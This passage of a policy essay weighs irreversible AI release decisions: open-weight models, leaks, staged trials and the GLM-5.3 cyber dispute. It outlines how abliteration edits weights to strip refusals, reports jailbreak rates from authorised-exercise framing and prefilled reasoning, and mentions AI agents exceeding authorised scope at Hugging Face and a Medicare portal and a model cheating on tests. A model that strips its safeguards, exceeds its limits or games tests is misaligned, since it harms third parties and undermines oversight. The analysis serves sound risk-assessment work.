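### Why copies stay out of reach

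Bengio and colleagues wrote in the first International AI Safety Report (January 2025) that nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of all existing copies of an open-weight model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise wrote that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Part of the problem is that nobody knows where the copies are. People can pass the files between private machines without leaving a record, and a model running on someone's own hardware sends no logs to its developer. Licences help little. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade military use.

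A corrected version of a model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Someone who values the fault will keep the old version.

Safeguards inside the model don't last either. The quickest way to remove them is "abliteration". A model's refusals depend largely on one pattern in its internal activity, which a user can find by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. Anthropic tried this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that refusals fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while the model kept most of its general scientific ability. Several other developers published altered versions within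 days of the launch.

People can also remove safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by training the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), and standard tests often missed the change. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data should be a longer-lasting safeguard, because an attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned. But it is hard to leave out the material useful for cyberattacks, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

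Later work can also give published weights new abilities. In March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced its LLaMA models, researchers at Stanford spent under $600 to teach the smallest one to follow instructions. If such improvements make the harm grow by 30% a year, the total harm rises from $2h$ to $5h$ under the earlier assumptions. The developer of a hosted model could stop this growth by withdrawing access.

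Taking down the original files might still prevent a little harm, since some careless misusers would not look for another copy. If takedown stopped 5% of the continuing harm after a month, φ would be about 0.95 and the expected loss 0.55 instead of 0.58. Society can also adapt, for example by fixing the flaws the model is good at finding. If adaptation doubled the decay rate from 0.5 to 1 a year, the full harm would halve. But φ would remain at 1, because this adaptation does not depend on the developer withdrawing anything.

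### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They called the method malicious fine-tuning. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking puzzles. Finally, they compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

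The altered gpt-oss did worse overall, though sometimes only slightly, than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below the "High" risk level in both fields. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them much, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

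A worst-case test suits an irreversible step because the developer is deciding about every version of the model anyone will make from the weights. Testing gpt-oss only as OpenAI shipped it would have measured a version that a criminal had no reason to use. With a hosted model, most users get the version the developer serves, and the developer can add a filter or withdraw access if tests miss a way around its safeguards. An irreversible step also requires stronger evidence. In the earlier worked example, five developers who corrected for the curse each had to be 97% sure that a step was good if nobody could undo it, and a test of the shipped version alone can hardly justify that much confidence.

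But the worst case in August 2025 was only what OpenAI's staff could produce at the time. Two years later, an attacker with a better training method or better software tools may be able to make the same weights more dangerous. OpenAI's failure to produce a very dangerous model is more reassuring because the company has unusual skill and computing power, but a developer that runs such a test should still leave a margin for later techniques.

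The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. This is sensible for a single release, but each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the harm that open models can do, the total becomes about 2.6 times as high, though every developer could truthfully call its own addition small.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

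*Anthropic回应开源争议，英伟达进一步牵头成立AI联盟* (吕, 2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 50 companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open models. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good, but objected to publishing the most capable ones because nobody can withdraw them or trace their use.

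Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An analyst told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given this reason for a delay before. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

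Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September, in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. On a set of flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks. Mythos Preview did so in 6%, and two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

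Anthropic's researchers also tried realistic tasks. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two published flaws into a working attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's.

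GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. When the researchers presented the same kind of request as an authorised security exercise, it complied 64% of the time. When they wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, the rate rose to 92%. The abliterated version, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, always complied. Anthropic says the methods it tried did not work on its own safeguarded models, whose weights users cannot edit.

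Others broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model for cyberattacks, but not that it matches the best closed models. Kumari reports that CAISI placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on attacks with many dependent steps. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

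Irregular's results are also a reason to discount some high scores. In tests of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined drew partly on code the model had memorised. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes separate tests in which the model broke its instructions. Memorised code is less useful to an attacker targeting private software, but it doesn't explain the previously unknown browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found.

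Supporters of open weights start from the needs of defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July that attackers already had frontier AI and that closed models had obstructed the investigation at Hugging Face, while an open model had helped to contain the intrusion. The open model was GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in promoting open models because it sells the chips they run on, but the evidence from Hugging Face does not depend on Nvidia's account.

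Another argument concerns power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. For users who fear losing access, irreversibility is an advantage. Nobody can do to a downloaded model what the US government did to Claude Fable 5 in June. Z.ai saw the commercial value of this and launched GLM-5.2 the day after that order, promising access without borders, as Lawfare reports. (CAISI dates the publication of the weights to 16 June, three days later.)

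Critics also point out that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic's success in making an abliterated model is unsurprising, because such models are common on Hugging Face. That is correct, and it supports Anthropic's main point. If anyone can routinely remove the refusals, Z.ai could not have made the release safe by training the model to refuse more often. The 64% and 92% figures therefore matter less than they seem to, and the important decision was whether to publish the weights at all.

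The evidence shows that Z.ai released a serious ability that nobody can take back, but not that the release does more harm than good. Fasano and colleagues themselves say the model can help defenders, and the Hugging Face case shows a real benefit, though from an older model doing forensic work. Zhang gives one reason to expect attackers to gain more at first: an attacker needs only one working attack, while a defender has to guard every way in. Whether the release does more harm than good will depend largely on how quickly people fix the flaws that such models find. If the release was a mistake, Z.ai will suffer very little of the harm and have almost no way to reduce it.

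### Chips, hosts and export controls

Running a large model costs much more than downloading its weights. The recommended deployment for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needs at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. This requirement puts a private copy out of reach for a teenager with a gaming computer, but it is less of an obstacle for an organised criminal group. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 64 of them cost about $1,500 for an eight-hour attack.

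Smaller models weaken this limit further. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators. This model produced the $20.40 attack. Limits on computing power also protect less each year as chips improve and developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

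Many users pay a hosting company to run the weights for them. A host can screen requests, keep records and cut off a customer, much as the developer of a closed model can. Whether this produces a useful $r$ depends on how much misuse passes through hosts that cooperate. The model in the earlier example does 3 units of harm and 2 units of good a year. Suppose that a tenth of the harm passes through cooperative hosts and that half of those misusers move elsewhere when the hosts begin screening. Screening then prevents 0.15 units of harm. If honest users lose 0.02 units of good as a result, the net benefit, and so $r$, is 0.13, which lowers φ to about 0.88.

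If the hosts dropped the model, they would prevent the same 0.15 units of harm but could easily destroy 0.4 units of good, because honest businesses rely on commercial hosts more than criminals do. Hosts therefore do better to screen an open model's users than to stop offering the model. The developer doesn't control what the hosts do, so it should not count on this reduction in harm when it decides whether to publish.

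Export controls face the same division between the weights and the means of running them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security expects controls on open models themselves to be "porous and ineffective". American law also helps little once weights are out. A January 2025 Biden administration rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

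Physical goods are easier to control than files. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the American Action Forum describes an extension of these controls to remote cloud computing. Such measures can make it harder for a foreign group to run thousands of copies of a downloaded model, and can slow foreign developers training the next one. They do not stop a criminal from renting chips legally in a permitted country, and an American order cannot make a Chinese company withhold its weights.

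Amodei concedes that a ban alone would not remove the danger, because malicious users don't obtain their models legally. He favours limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests before release. Only the tests can catch a mistake while it is still avoidable, and they need the cooperation of the country where the developer works.

### Whether a substitute would arrive anyway

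Developers who publish weights often argue that someone else would soon have published equivalent ones. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a version of this argument from the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls. They argue that restricting American models without a plan for comparable open models does not slow the spread of dangerous abilities and leaves American defenders worse equipped.

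The size of the effect depends on the wait. As with a public API, a release adds only the harm done before an equivalent would have arrived. If it does harm at a rate of $h$ a year and an equivalent open model would otherwise arrive at a rate of λ a year, its added harm falls from $h/\rho$ to

$$\frac{h}{\rho+\lambda}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.5 and an average wait of four months, λ is 3, and the added harm is 0.5/3.5, or about 14% of the full amount. (If newer open models are one reason why $\rho$ is as high as 0.5, this counts some of them twice, and the true share is higher.)

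Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones seem to give the length of the wait. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research institute Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Zhang cites a later Epoch estimate of six months to a year. The gap seems to have narrowed for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, but only 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

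The lag between closed and open models is the time from a closed model's release to the first open model that matches it. The substitute argument depends on the time from that open model's release until a different developer releases an equivalent one. If only one company published weights, its models could stay four months behind closed ones and no second open model would ever arrive. If two companies published equivalent models in the same week, the wait would be a few days, even with a two-year lag. A closed model with good safeguards is not a substitute either, because it does not give an attacker the same help.

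There is little evidence on how long the wait for a rival model actually is. CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was available by late September 2026, so the wait for a stronger rival to GLM-5.2 was at most fifteen weeks. Five weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still scored zero on the Anthropic test on which GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. Z.ai's own next model should not count as a rival in either case, since a company cannot excuse one release by pointing to another it plans to make.

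A substitute may also depend on the launch it is supposed to excuse. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, the release of the closed models helped create the open alternative.

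The argument becomes circular when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers have equivalent models and each would publish at a rate of 0.75 a year. Each can then say that the other four make λ equal to 3 and that its own release adds only 14% of the harm. Yet if all five held back, none of the harm would occur. The table shows how the share changes with the number of others who would publish.

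| Other developers who would publish | Average wait for an equivalent | Share of the full harm that one release adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 14% |
| 2 | 8 months | 25% |
| 1 | 16 months | 40% |
| 0 | No equivalent arrives | 100% |

When one developer credibly refuses to release its model's weights, each of the others becomes more responsible for the effects of its own release. Developers therefore have reason to make such commitments publicly, and to doubt a company that justifies a release by citing its rivals' plans without asking those rivals.

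The most common misuse of the argument is to discount the harm but not the benefit. If an equivalent model would bring the same dangers in four months, it would bring the same benefits too, so both shrink to 14% of their full value. This lowers the stakes but doesn't make a bad release good. In the earlier worked example, a developer had to be 91% sure before acting. A developer that wrongly discounts only the harm counts a bad step as −1.43 instead of −10 and acts when it is 59% sure. With five such developers, the chance that at least one takes a bad step rises from 7.6% to 47%. If the others were in fact holding back, no substitute arrives, and the expected loss on a bad step is 4.7 instead of 0.76.

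A company's private benefits do not shrink in the same way. Being first brings it users and reputation that a later rival can't easily take away, so the threat of a substitute may make it rush its release. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company estimate λ.

A release can still do harm even if the 14% estimate is correct. Four months can be long enough to fix many flaws. Trusted defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's gated programme for Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws before comparable open models appeared.

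### Leaks and thefts

Weights can also leak when every developer has decided against publishing them. Suppose that five companies hold equivalent models and that each has a 3% chance a year of losing control of its weights. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.97^5$, or about 14%, in one year and about 37% over three years. If all five companies relied on the same vulnerable software, their leaks would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be lower.

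The arithmetic of leaks resembles that of the unilateralist's curse, but the remedies for the curse do not work here. No developer overestimated the value of a leak, so a vote or a higher standard of proof would not have prevented one. Better security, fewer holders and fewer copies would help.

The best-known leak came from people with permission to use the model. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers also leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the source.

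Both cases suggest that counting companies understates how many actors hold the weights. If a developer gives its weights to 50 partners and each has an independent 0.5% chance a year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% a year. Serving the model from the developer's own machines avoids most of this risk.

Confirmed thefts from a leading developer would be better evidence about outside attackers, but as of December 2025 the International AI Safety Report had found none. The intrusion at Hugging Face was similar to such a theft, since an attacker with the same access as OpenAI's agents might have looked for unreleased weights.

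Stolen weights may do less harm than published ones, because a thief who wants an advantage will probably not share them. But they may do more harm per user if the thief is a hostile government. The developer might not learn of the theft for months, and would not warn anyone until then.

Leaks also weaken the substitute argument. The five 3% risks add up to a λ of about 0.15 a year. If no developer would publish on purpose, a deliberate release would still add 0.5/0.65, or about 77% of the full harm, even if a leaked copy spread as widely as a published one. At these rates, the chance that a model would have leaked anyway is a poor justification for releasing it. The other 23% is the expected harm from leaks if no one publishes, a risk the developers take on by creating and keeping the models.

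A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to use can end its own part of the risk by deleting every copy of the weights. If it only stops running the model, the 3% risk remains for as long as the files exist. Once the weights are published, the developer has no equivalent way to end the risk.

### Published methods

A developer can spread an ability without releasing any weights by publishing how to produce it. Nobody can recall a published method either, but readers still need data, skill and computing power to build a model with it. The main effect of publication is therefore to raise λ, the rate at which others arrive at the same ability. Suppose a dangerous open model would take a year to appear on average, and publishing a training method cuts this to six months. The expected harm rises from 67% to 80% of the harm an open model available today would do, so publication adds 13%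 of that harm.

Some methods take effect much faster. Researchers published the finding behind abliteration in 2024, and two years later it took other people only days to apply the technique to GLM-5.3. A method can also outlast the models it was first tried on, so its harm may decay more slowly than the 0.5 a year assumed for a single model. Its benefits may also last longer. Developers can use the research on abliteration to study why refusals are so easy to remove, and a method for finding software flaws will help defenders for as long as it works.

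## Choosing whether to try, wait or release

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it cannot undo publication. Starting with hosting keeps the choice open, and that can be worth more than releasing the weights immediately, even when release looks good.

### What an open choice is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a natural area. A planner who preserves the area can still build on it after learning more about its value, but one who builds now cannot act on what they learn later. They concluded that a planner should reduce the expected benefits of building to account for this lost choice, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

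In an invented example, publishing a model's weights is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 otherwise, so releasing now is worth 6 − 4.8, or 1.2 on average. The developer could run a hosted trial first. Trying a bad model this way does 1 unit of harm, and the delay cuts the later gain from a good model to 9. The trial catches 75% of bad models, and the developer never publishes those.

| Choice | Result if the model is good (60%) | Average result if the model is bad (40%) | Overall average |
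|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Trial, then release unless it finds a fault | +9 | −1 − 0.25 × 12 = −4 | 3.8 |

If the trial catches a share $c$ of bad models, it is worth $0.2 + 4.8c$. This exceeds 1.2 when $c$ is above about 21%, so even a fairly poor trial is worth running here.

All of this depends on the developer acting on what it finds. A company that will release whatever the trial shows gets 0.2 from running it, less than from releasing at once, because the trial adds delay and harm without changing the decision. In reviewing earlier research, Tewari (2026) similarly notes in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that a staged decision contains a real option only if there is still a choice to make at the end.

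The trial must also do much less harm than the release. In the example, the trial is better than an immediate release as long as it does less than 7.5 units of harm when the model is bad. It can be the better choice even with many false alarms. If the trial also wrongly identified 10% of good models as bad, it would still be worth about 3.3, and it would remain better than an immediate release until that share reached nearly half.

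Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, designed his own model for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, but one of his results also applies here. If the average outcome stays the same, greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting or running a pilot without changing the value of committing now. If the stakes in the example rise to +15 and −19.5, an immediate release is still worth 1.2, but the trial, with the gain again cut by 1, is worth about 6.1 instead of 3.8.

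Better defences, by contrast, reduce the trial's advantage over releasing now. If they halve the damage from a bad release to 6, releasing now is worth 3.6 and the trial 4.4, so the advantage falls from 2.6 to 0.8. Gans likewise finds that reducing the harm makes learning about it less valuable when adoption is reversible and people learn about harm through use.

### When several developers run trials

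A rival can make a trial pointless. Suppose a fault found in the trial would persuade every developer to hold back, but a rival publishes an equivalent model with the same fault before the trial ends. The harm then happens whatever the trial's result, and the trial is worth only 0.2.

How much this matters depends on the trial's length. If an equivalent takes four months to appear on average, as in the earlier substitute example, a one-month trial has a 22% chance of coming too late and is worth about 3.0. A six-month trial has a 78% chance of coming too late and, if it catches no more faults than the shorter one, is worth about 1.0, which is less than releasing now.

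The unilateralist's curse also applies to the trials themselves, because the most optimistic developer is now the one whose trial found nothing. If five developers each test an equivalent model, and each trial independently catches a bad model 75% of the time, the chance that at least one developer misses the fault and publishes is $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%. Even if the five trials together do no more harm than one, they are worth only about 1.3, barely more than an immediate release.

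Sharing the results restores the value of the trials. If a fault found by one developer stops all five, about one bad model in a thousand gets through, and the trials are worth about 5.0. A 10% false-alarm rate would then block 41% of good models, since any one trial could stop a release, but the trials would still be worth about 2.8. In practice, trials of similar models tend to miss the same faults, which makes sharing less useful but also makes separate trials less dangerous than they would be at 76%.

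### Learning over time and learning through use

A trial is worthwhile because use reveals something that waiting would not. If laboratory tests would reveal just as much, a developer could wait and avoid the harm of the trial. Acemoglu and Lensman, who recommend slow adoption of a new technology, and Gans, who often recommends fast adoption, differ mainly on whether use reveals more than waiting.

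In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not it adopts the technology. Early adoption therefore exposes more sectors to lasting damage without speeding up learning. The best course is to start with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and to speed up adoption only once a disaster looks unlikely.

Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot then abandon it. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or nearly 60 if the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Faster improvement delays adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

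The schedule is also slow because a year without a disaster provides little evidence of safety. After one such year, the 20% chance falls only to about 19%, and after 20 years it is still about 8%. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are a poor guide to how long anyone should wait for a particular AI model, because a week of good testing can provide more evidence than a year without a disaster.

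Gans's planner learns about a technology only by using it, so it may adopt one that looks slightly bad to find out whether it is harmful. The planner drops the technology when harm appears if adoption is reversible, but otherwise has to weigh what it would learn against damage it could not stop later.

The earlier example from Gans had a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, damage of 11 if the technology is harmful, and a weight of 0.9 on the second period. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period and adds a version in which laboratory tests have a 50% chance of finding any harm before the second period, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

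| How the planner learns | Can the planner reverse adoption? | If the chance of harm is 8% | If the chance of harm is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Makes no difference | All | None |
| Laboratory tests | No | None | None |
| Laboratory tests | Yes | All | None |
| Use | No | 58% | 44% |
| Use | Yes | All | All |

(The 58% and 44% come from maximising the planner's payoff directly, because the formula printed in the draft does not follow from it.)

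Planners who agree about the danger can therefore reach opposite decisions. If they all put it at 10%, a planner who can learn from use and change course adopts the technology everywhere, while one who can learn from tests waits. A planner who can learn only from use, and can't change course, tries it on a limited scale.

Releasing a chatbot with a visible fault fits Gans's reversible case well, because people notice the fault as they use the product and the developer can restore the old version. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is an example. Some faults in internal agents also appear only in use, but a single run can do lasting damage outside the company, so a small trial suits these agents better than a large one.

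Open-weight release is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's case. Nobody can reverse it, and a developer can learn a good deal beforehand from hosted use or from trying to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer can learn some things only by publishing, such as what thousands of strangers will build from the weights, but that knowledge can inform only later releases.

Gans's partial adoption is also hard to reproduce when developers release model weights. A developer can't limit the weights to 44% of the world, because anyone who has them can pass them on. The nearest equivalents are publishing a smaller model or offering gated access.

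Hidden misuse through an API fits neither model well. Use of the AI causes the harm, as Gans assumes, but may not reveal it. If criminals conceal what they do, a million more users will add many more victims than warnings. Investigation and monitoring then matter more than the speed of adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans less than their recommendations suggest. They concede that early adoption may help people learn, and they propose further study of trying a technology in a few sectors. They also point out that companies tend to adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A developer that cites Gans to justify a quick launch should therefore explain what it expects to learn from users and what it will do if the results are bad.

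### Commey's comparison of four release policies

Commey compares four ways to release a model that is useful for both attack and defence:

- controlled access, through a hosted or gated service;
- a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model before the public gets the weights;
- open weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

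Each policy gets a score for social welfare,

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,(b - H)\,dt - I$$

where $b$ is the yearly benefit, $H$ the expected yearly harm and $\rho$ the discount rate. The last term, $I$, is the irreversibility term. It is a one-off cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall the model, and it leaves out ordinary misuse, which $H$ already counts. Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35, so a one-off cost of 0.38 weighs as much as a loss of about 0.13 every year.

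| Policy | Irreversibility cost | Welfare at the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.38, discounted to the release date | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0 | −1.459 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 0.52 | −1.955 |

All these inputs are illustrative assumptions, and only the differences between the scores matter. The defender-first window scores highest, by only 0.045. Its length is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allows, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation.

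The ranking depends heavily on the irreversibility cost, which nobody has measured. If it were above about 0.73 for safeguarded weights, instead of 0.38, controlled access would rank above publishing them immediately. A developer could reach either conclusion with a reasonable-looking value.

At Commey's baseline, the chosen defenders need about five months on average to put their protection in place, and attackers need just over a year to find a substitute. The earlier formula for a defender-first window then gives the defenders about a 72% chance of finishing in time. If defenders instead take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely improve the odds. The developer would do better to help defenders work faster, for example by paying for software fixes.

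Commey tests how far the ranking depends on the inputs by varying thirteen of them together over 2,048 combinations and counting how often each policy ranks first. He then repeats the test with narrower and wider bounds.

| Bounds on the inputs | Controlled access comes first | A defender-first window or safeguarded weights come first | Minimally restricted weights come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7.7% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
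| Reference | 18.3% | 74.9% | 6.8% |
| Wide | 32.3% | 57.1% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of combinations, not probabilities. Controlled access comes first four times as often under the wide bounds as under the narrow ones, although no fact about AI has changed. Within the reference bounds, it comes first in 2.5% of combinations when misuse by unskilled attackers is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Evidence about such misuse would therefore be especially useful to a developer choosing between the policies.

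Commey's model also leaves out option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. The laboratory commits at the start to a policy and its timing, so it publishes the weights at the end of the window whatever it has learned. A developer that was free to cancel the release could do at least as well, and better if the window sometimes revealed a serious fault. Option value therefore strengthens the case for the window, which already ranks first, and for controlled access with the possibility of a later release.

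### How long developers have waited

Commey records when developers released the weights of five models. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day the models were announced, so nobody outside the companies could learn much about them beforehand. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, in November 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later.

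Mistral, a French developer, also offered hosted access to a model before releasing its weights. It opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. That was two days after the planned date given in Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*.

How much a developer can learn from such an interval depends on how quickly faults appear. If a fault takes a month on average to appear, the chance that it does so within $t$ days is $1 - e^{-t/30.4}$. The table gives this chance for each of the three intervals, along with the corresponding chance for faults that take a year on average.

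| Model | Days before the weights came out | Faults that would show if the average is one month | Faults that would show if the average is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 264 | Over 99% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 23 | 53% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 30% | 3% |

The 21% threshold from the worked example is too strict for the shorter intervals, because a delay of a few weeks hardly reduces the later benefits. If the gain stays at 10, a trial is worthwhile once it catches about 8% of bad models. By that standard, both 2026 previews were long enough for faults that users notice quickly but too short for hidden misuse. A trial would need to last about six weeks to catch 75% of the faults that users notice quickly.

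These are upper limits on what anyone could learn from hosted use. Users of a hosted model can't edit its weights, so a preview gives little evidence about what happens when someone removes the safeguards or trains the model further. Only deliberate tests can show that before publication.

Unlike the other two companies, OpenAI used the 264 days to release smaller versions of GPT-2 before the largest one. These releases were also irreversible, but a small model is likely to do less harm than a large one, so each stage risked less than the next. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The interval was long enough to make that finding informative, though the smaller versions may have been too weak to attract the misuse that OpenAI feared.

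Mistral's 23-day wait had a clearer purpose than a simple delay, because security experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions before the public release, according to Cybernews. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities much faster than ordinary use. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, also tested the preview. The model scored 82% on one cybersecurity test but only 51% and 16% on two others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

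These trials provide less certain evidence about the published model. In ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral says that the training behind the preview was still going on and that it expected large improvements within weeks. Preview users may therefore have tested a weaker model than the one Mistral published. A developer that wants to learn from a trial should finish training first or repeat the trial with the final version.

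Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards, news.at reports. According to the company, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. These refusals help against casual misuse, but the abliteration of GLM-5.3 showed how easily people can remove them from published weights.

It is also unclear whether the preview could have stopped the release. Mistral had promised the weights by the end of the month, and breaking that promise would have disappointed its customers. Moonshot AI left itself even less time. A developer can make its trial more credible by saying beforehand which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

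### A release that an earlier stage stopped

A trial's result can decide whether a release goes ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal.

Outsiders can't tell whether the release would have done serious harm, so the decision may have been a false alarm. But OpenAI's agents had already shown this kind of fault when they exceeded their limits at Hugging Face and on the Medicare portal, and both times other organisations were harmed before OpenAI noticed. This time, tests found the problem before the public had access.

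Stopping at this stage was much less disruptive than a recall would have been, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. OpenAI could still release GPT-6.1 Astra later if it corrected the fault and showed that the correction worked.

The next planned step was a hosted release, which OpenAI could have withdrawn, so the case shows the value of stopping a partly reversible step. For a fault that users would soon report, OpenAI might have lost little by launching and then reacting. But an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems can finish within hours, and for harm that quick the earlier estimate of the residual share was about 0.84. Catching the fault before launch was therefore worth nearly as much as if the release had been irreversible.

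Internal tests can themselves do harm, as at Hugging Face, so a cautious developer would first test a model in a truly isolated environment, then move to limited internal use, gated access and a public API. It would publish the weights last, if at all. Each step should depend on the results of the previous one.

### When waiting closes options

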